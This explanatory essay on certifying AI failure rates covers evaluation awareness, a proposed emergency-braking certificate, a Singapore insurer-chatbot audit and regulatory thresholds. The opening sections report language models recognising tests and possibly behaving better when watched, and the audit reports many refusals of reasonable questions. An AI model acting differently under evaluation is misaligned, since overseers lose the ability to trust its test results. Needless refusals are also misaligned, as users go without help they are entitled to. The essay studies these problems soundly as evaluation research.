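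Other studies found that recognising a test had little or no effect on models' behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added and removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, which had limited effect on what the models did. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed the internal signal for test recognition in two models, and neither showed more self-preservation.

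Suppose a model recognises a share r of test prompts as tests, behaves perfectly on those, and behaves normally on the rest. If recognition is unrelated to how risky a prompt is, the upper bound for real use is the test's bound divided by 1 − r. AdvBench's bound of 0.57% then becomes 1.05% for r = 45.5% and 5.7% for r = 90%. If the model recognises every prompt, the test provides no information about real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a simulation because it expects no real consequences, in which case the test would overstate the risk.

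Adding more prompts doesn't correct for this, and a tester with only query access can't measure r directly. As a partial remedy, a tester can take real conversations, remove the last answer and have the new model write it, as Williams and colleagues (2025) propose. This also makes the test inputs more like real traffic. But Li and colleagues found that such conversations still carried traces of the model that produced the originals, even after they regenerated up to nine messages.

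*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### A certificate for emergency braking

Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 that governments base certification on threshold tests. In the first stage, a regulator publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the certificate covers. In the second stage, the developer shows by sampling that the system stays within that rate. After a significant update, the developer repeats the test against the same limit, without having to reveal the model's internals.

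Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They take the failure limit from aviation, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation, and divide it as a budget among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The failure rate under each condition is weighted by how often that condition occurs. If a third of the budget goes to scratched lenses, and cars drive with one for 1 hour in 1,000, the system is allowed to fail about once in 3 million hours of driving with a scratched lens.

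Dividing the budget this way makes the individual targets less extreme, but the overall limit is still far too low to verify by sampling. At 99% confidence, the clean-sheet test needs 4.6 billion hours without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl recommend for planning the sample size, requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials. Their tools, RoMA and gRoMA, avoid such large samples by extrapolating from a fitted curve. In gRoMA's published experiments, the error margin was five percentage points, 50 million times the braking limit.

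The units also differ, because the limit is a rate per hour and the tools estimate a rate per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a single misread image could cause a failure, and errors were independent, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. In practice, errors on successive images are correlated and a braking system can combine several images, so the conversion requires a model of the whole system, which the proposal doesn't provide.

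Levy and Perl describe the case as a proof of concept and leave a trial on a real system to future work. They report no network, sample size or measured failure rate, so the case illustrates the procedure but does not show that any braking system could pass.

### A chatbot audit in Singapore

A pilot published by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation tested a real product, a multinational insurer's public chatbot that gives road-safety advice from a document of about 200 pages. Verify-AI, the outside firm that tested it, had access only to its answers. The firm used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 questions about safe driving that the document didn't necessarily cover, and 50,000 attacks. It scored nearly all the answers with language-model judges, which it checked against human labels, and used statistical model checking to support both the results and the judges' reliability.

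The audit took only about 8 hours of the insurer's time, in meetings, and about 38 hours of the testers' time. The commercial models used to generate test cases cost less than £1,000. The testers found frequent hallucinations (invented facts) and many refusals of reasonable questions. But the case study gives no failure rates, threshold, error probability or verdict, so an outside reader can't tell what the statistical model checking proved.

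The published details also raise doubts about the assumptions. The testers generated the ordinary questions automatically from passages of one document, about 50 per page. If questions from the same page had a correlation of ρ = 0.1 with each other, the design effect would be 5.9, and the 10,000 questions would count as about 1,700 independent ones. The chatbot stops answering after ten consecutive queries, so a tester who doesn't start new conversations would record refusals caused by earlier queries. The testers designed the attacks to be as likely as possible to succeed, which helps find weaknesses, but the resulting success rate doesn't apply to ordinary users.

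The foundation's own conclusion about judges is cautious. It calls them viable but unreliable without further safeguards, and recommends human oversight.

### Whether any law names a failure rate

Levy and Perl reviewed the main AI rules of the European Union, China and the United States, along with the Council of Europe's convention on AI. They concluded that no major framework sets a numerical level of acceptable risk or a method for verifying it. The EU's AI Act requires evidence of accuracy, robustness and risk management for high-risk systems, but does not specify what form that evidence must take. The Act does include a numerical threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, but this measures the computation used to train a model, not how often the model fails.

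The review dates from April 2026 and doesn't discuss US state laws, so it can't answer the question for December. China may be an exception. A technical standard supporting its generative AI rules reportedly requires at least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. Even this requirement applies to the sample, not the true rate, so a model whose true failure rate is exactly 10% would pass about half the time.

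An amendment postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

### How much weight a certificate can bear

Supporters of certificates compare them with what regulators have now. Levy and Perl argue that developers mostly produce documentation of their procedures, which shows that they followed a process but contains no falsifiable claim about the system. A certified failure rate is falsifiable because another tester can repeat the test. Setting a limit also forces a public decision about how much harm is acceptable, which developers otherwise decide privately. Kaur thinks it is an overcorrection to call safety benchmarks close to worthless, since they can give real evidence about harms that occur around 1% of the time.

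Sceptics doubt that queries alone can support a decision to deploy a model. Because models can recognise tests, the think tank IAPS, in *Evaluation Awareness*, wants governments to keep models' reasoning readable, give outside evaluators meaningful access and strengthen safeguards after release. Feng and colleagues, who designed a certification test, warn against relying on certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards. Levy and Perl's comparison with aviation partly supports the sceptics. They say aviation sets a failure limit for each function but approves the software through a traceable development process and inspection of the code, not by sampling its failures.

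The objections are weaker for some uses than for others. A company that wants to know whether a chatbot gives wrong answers to more than 2% of ordinary questions can sample questions from its own traffic and have people check a few hundred answers. Those questions give the model little sign that it is being tested. For rare and catastrophic harms, the rate is too low to measure, and the test inputs are unlike real use and may give the model more signs of a test. Kaur proposes that for these harms developers should state that clean results cannot certify the model, and name the other evidence they are relying on.
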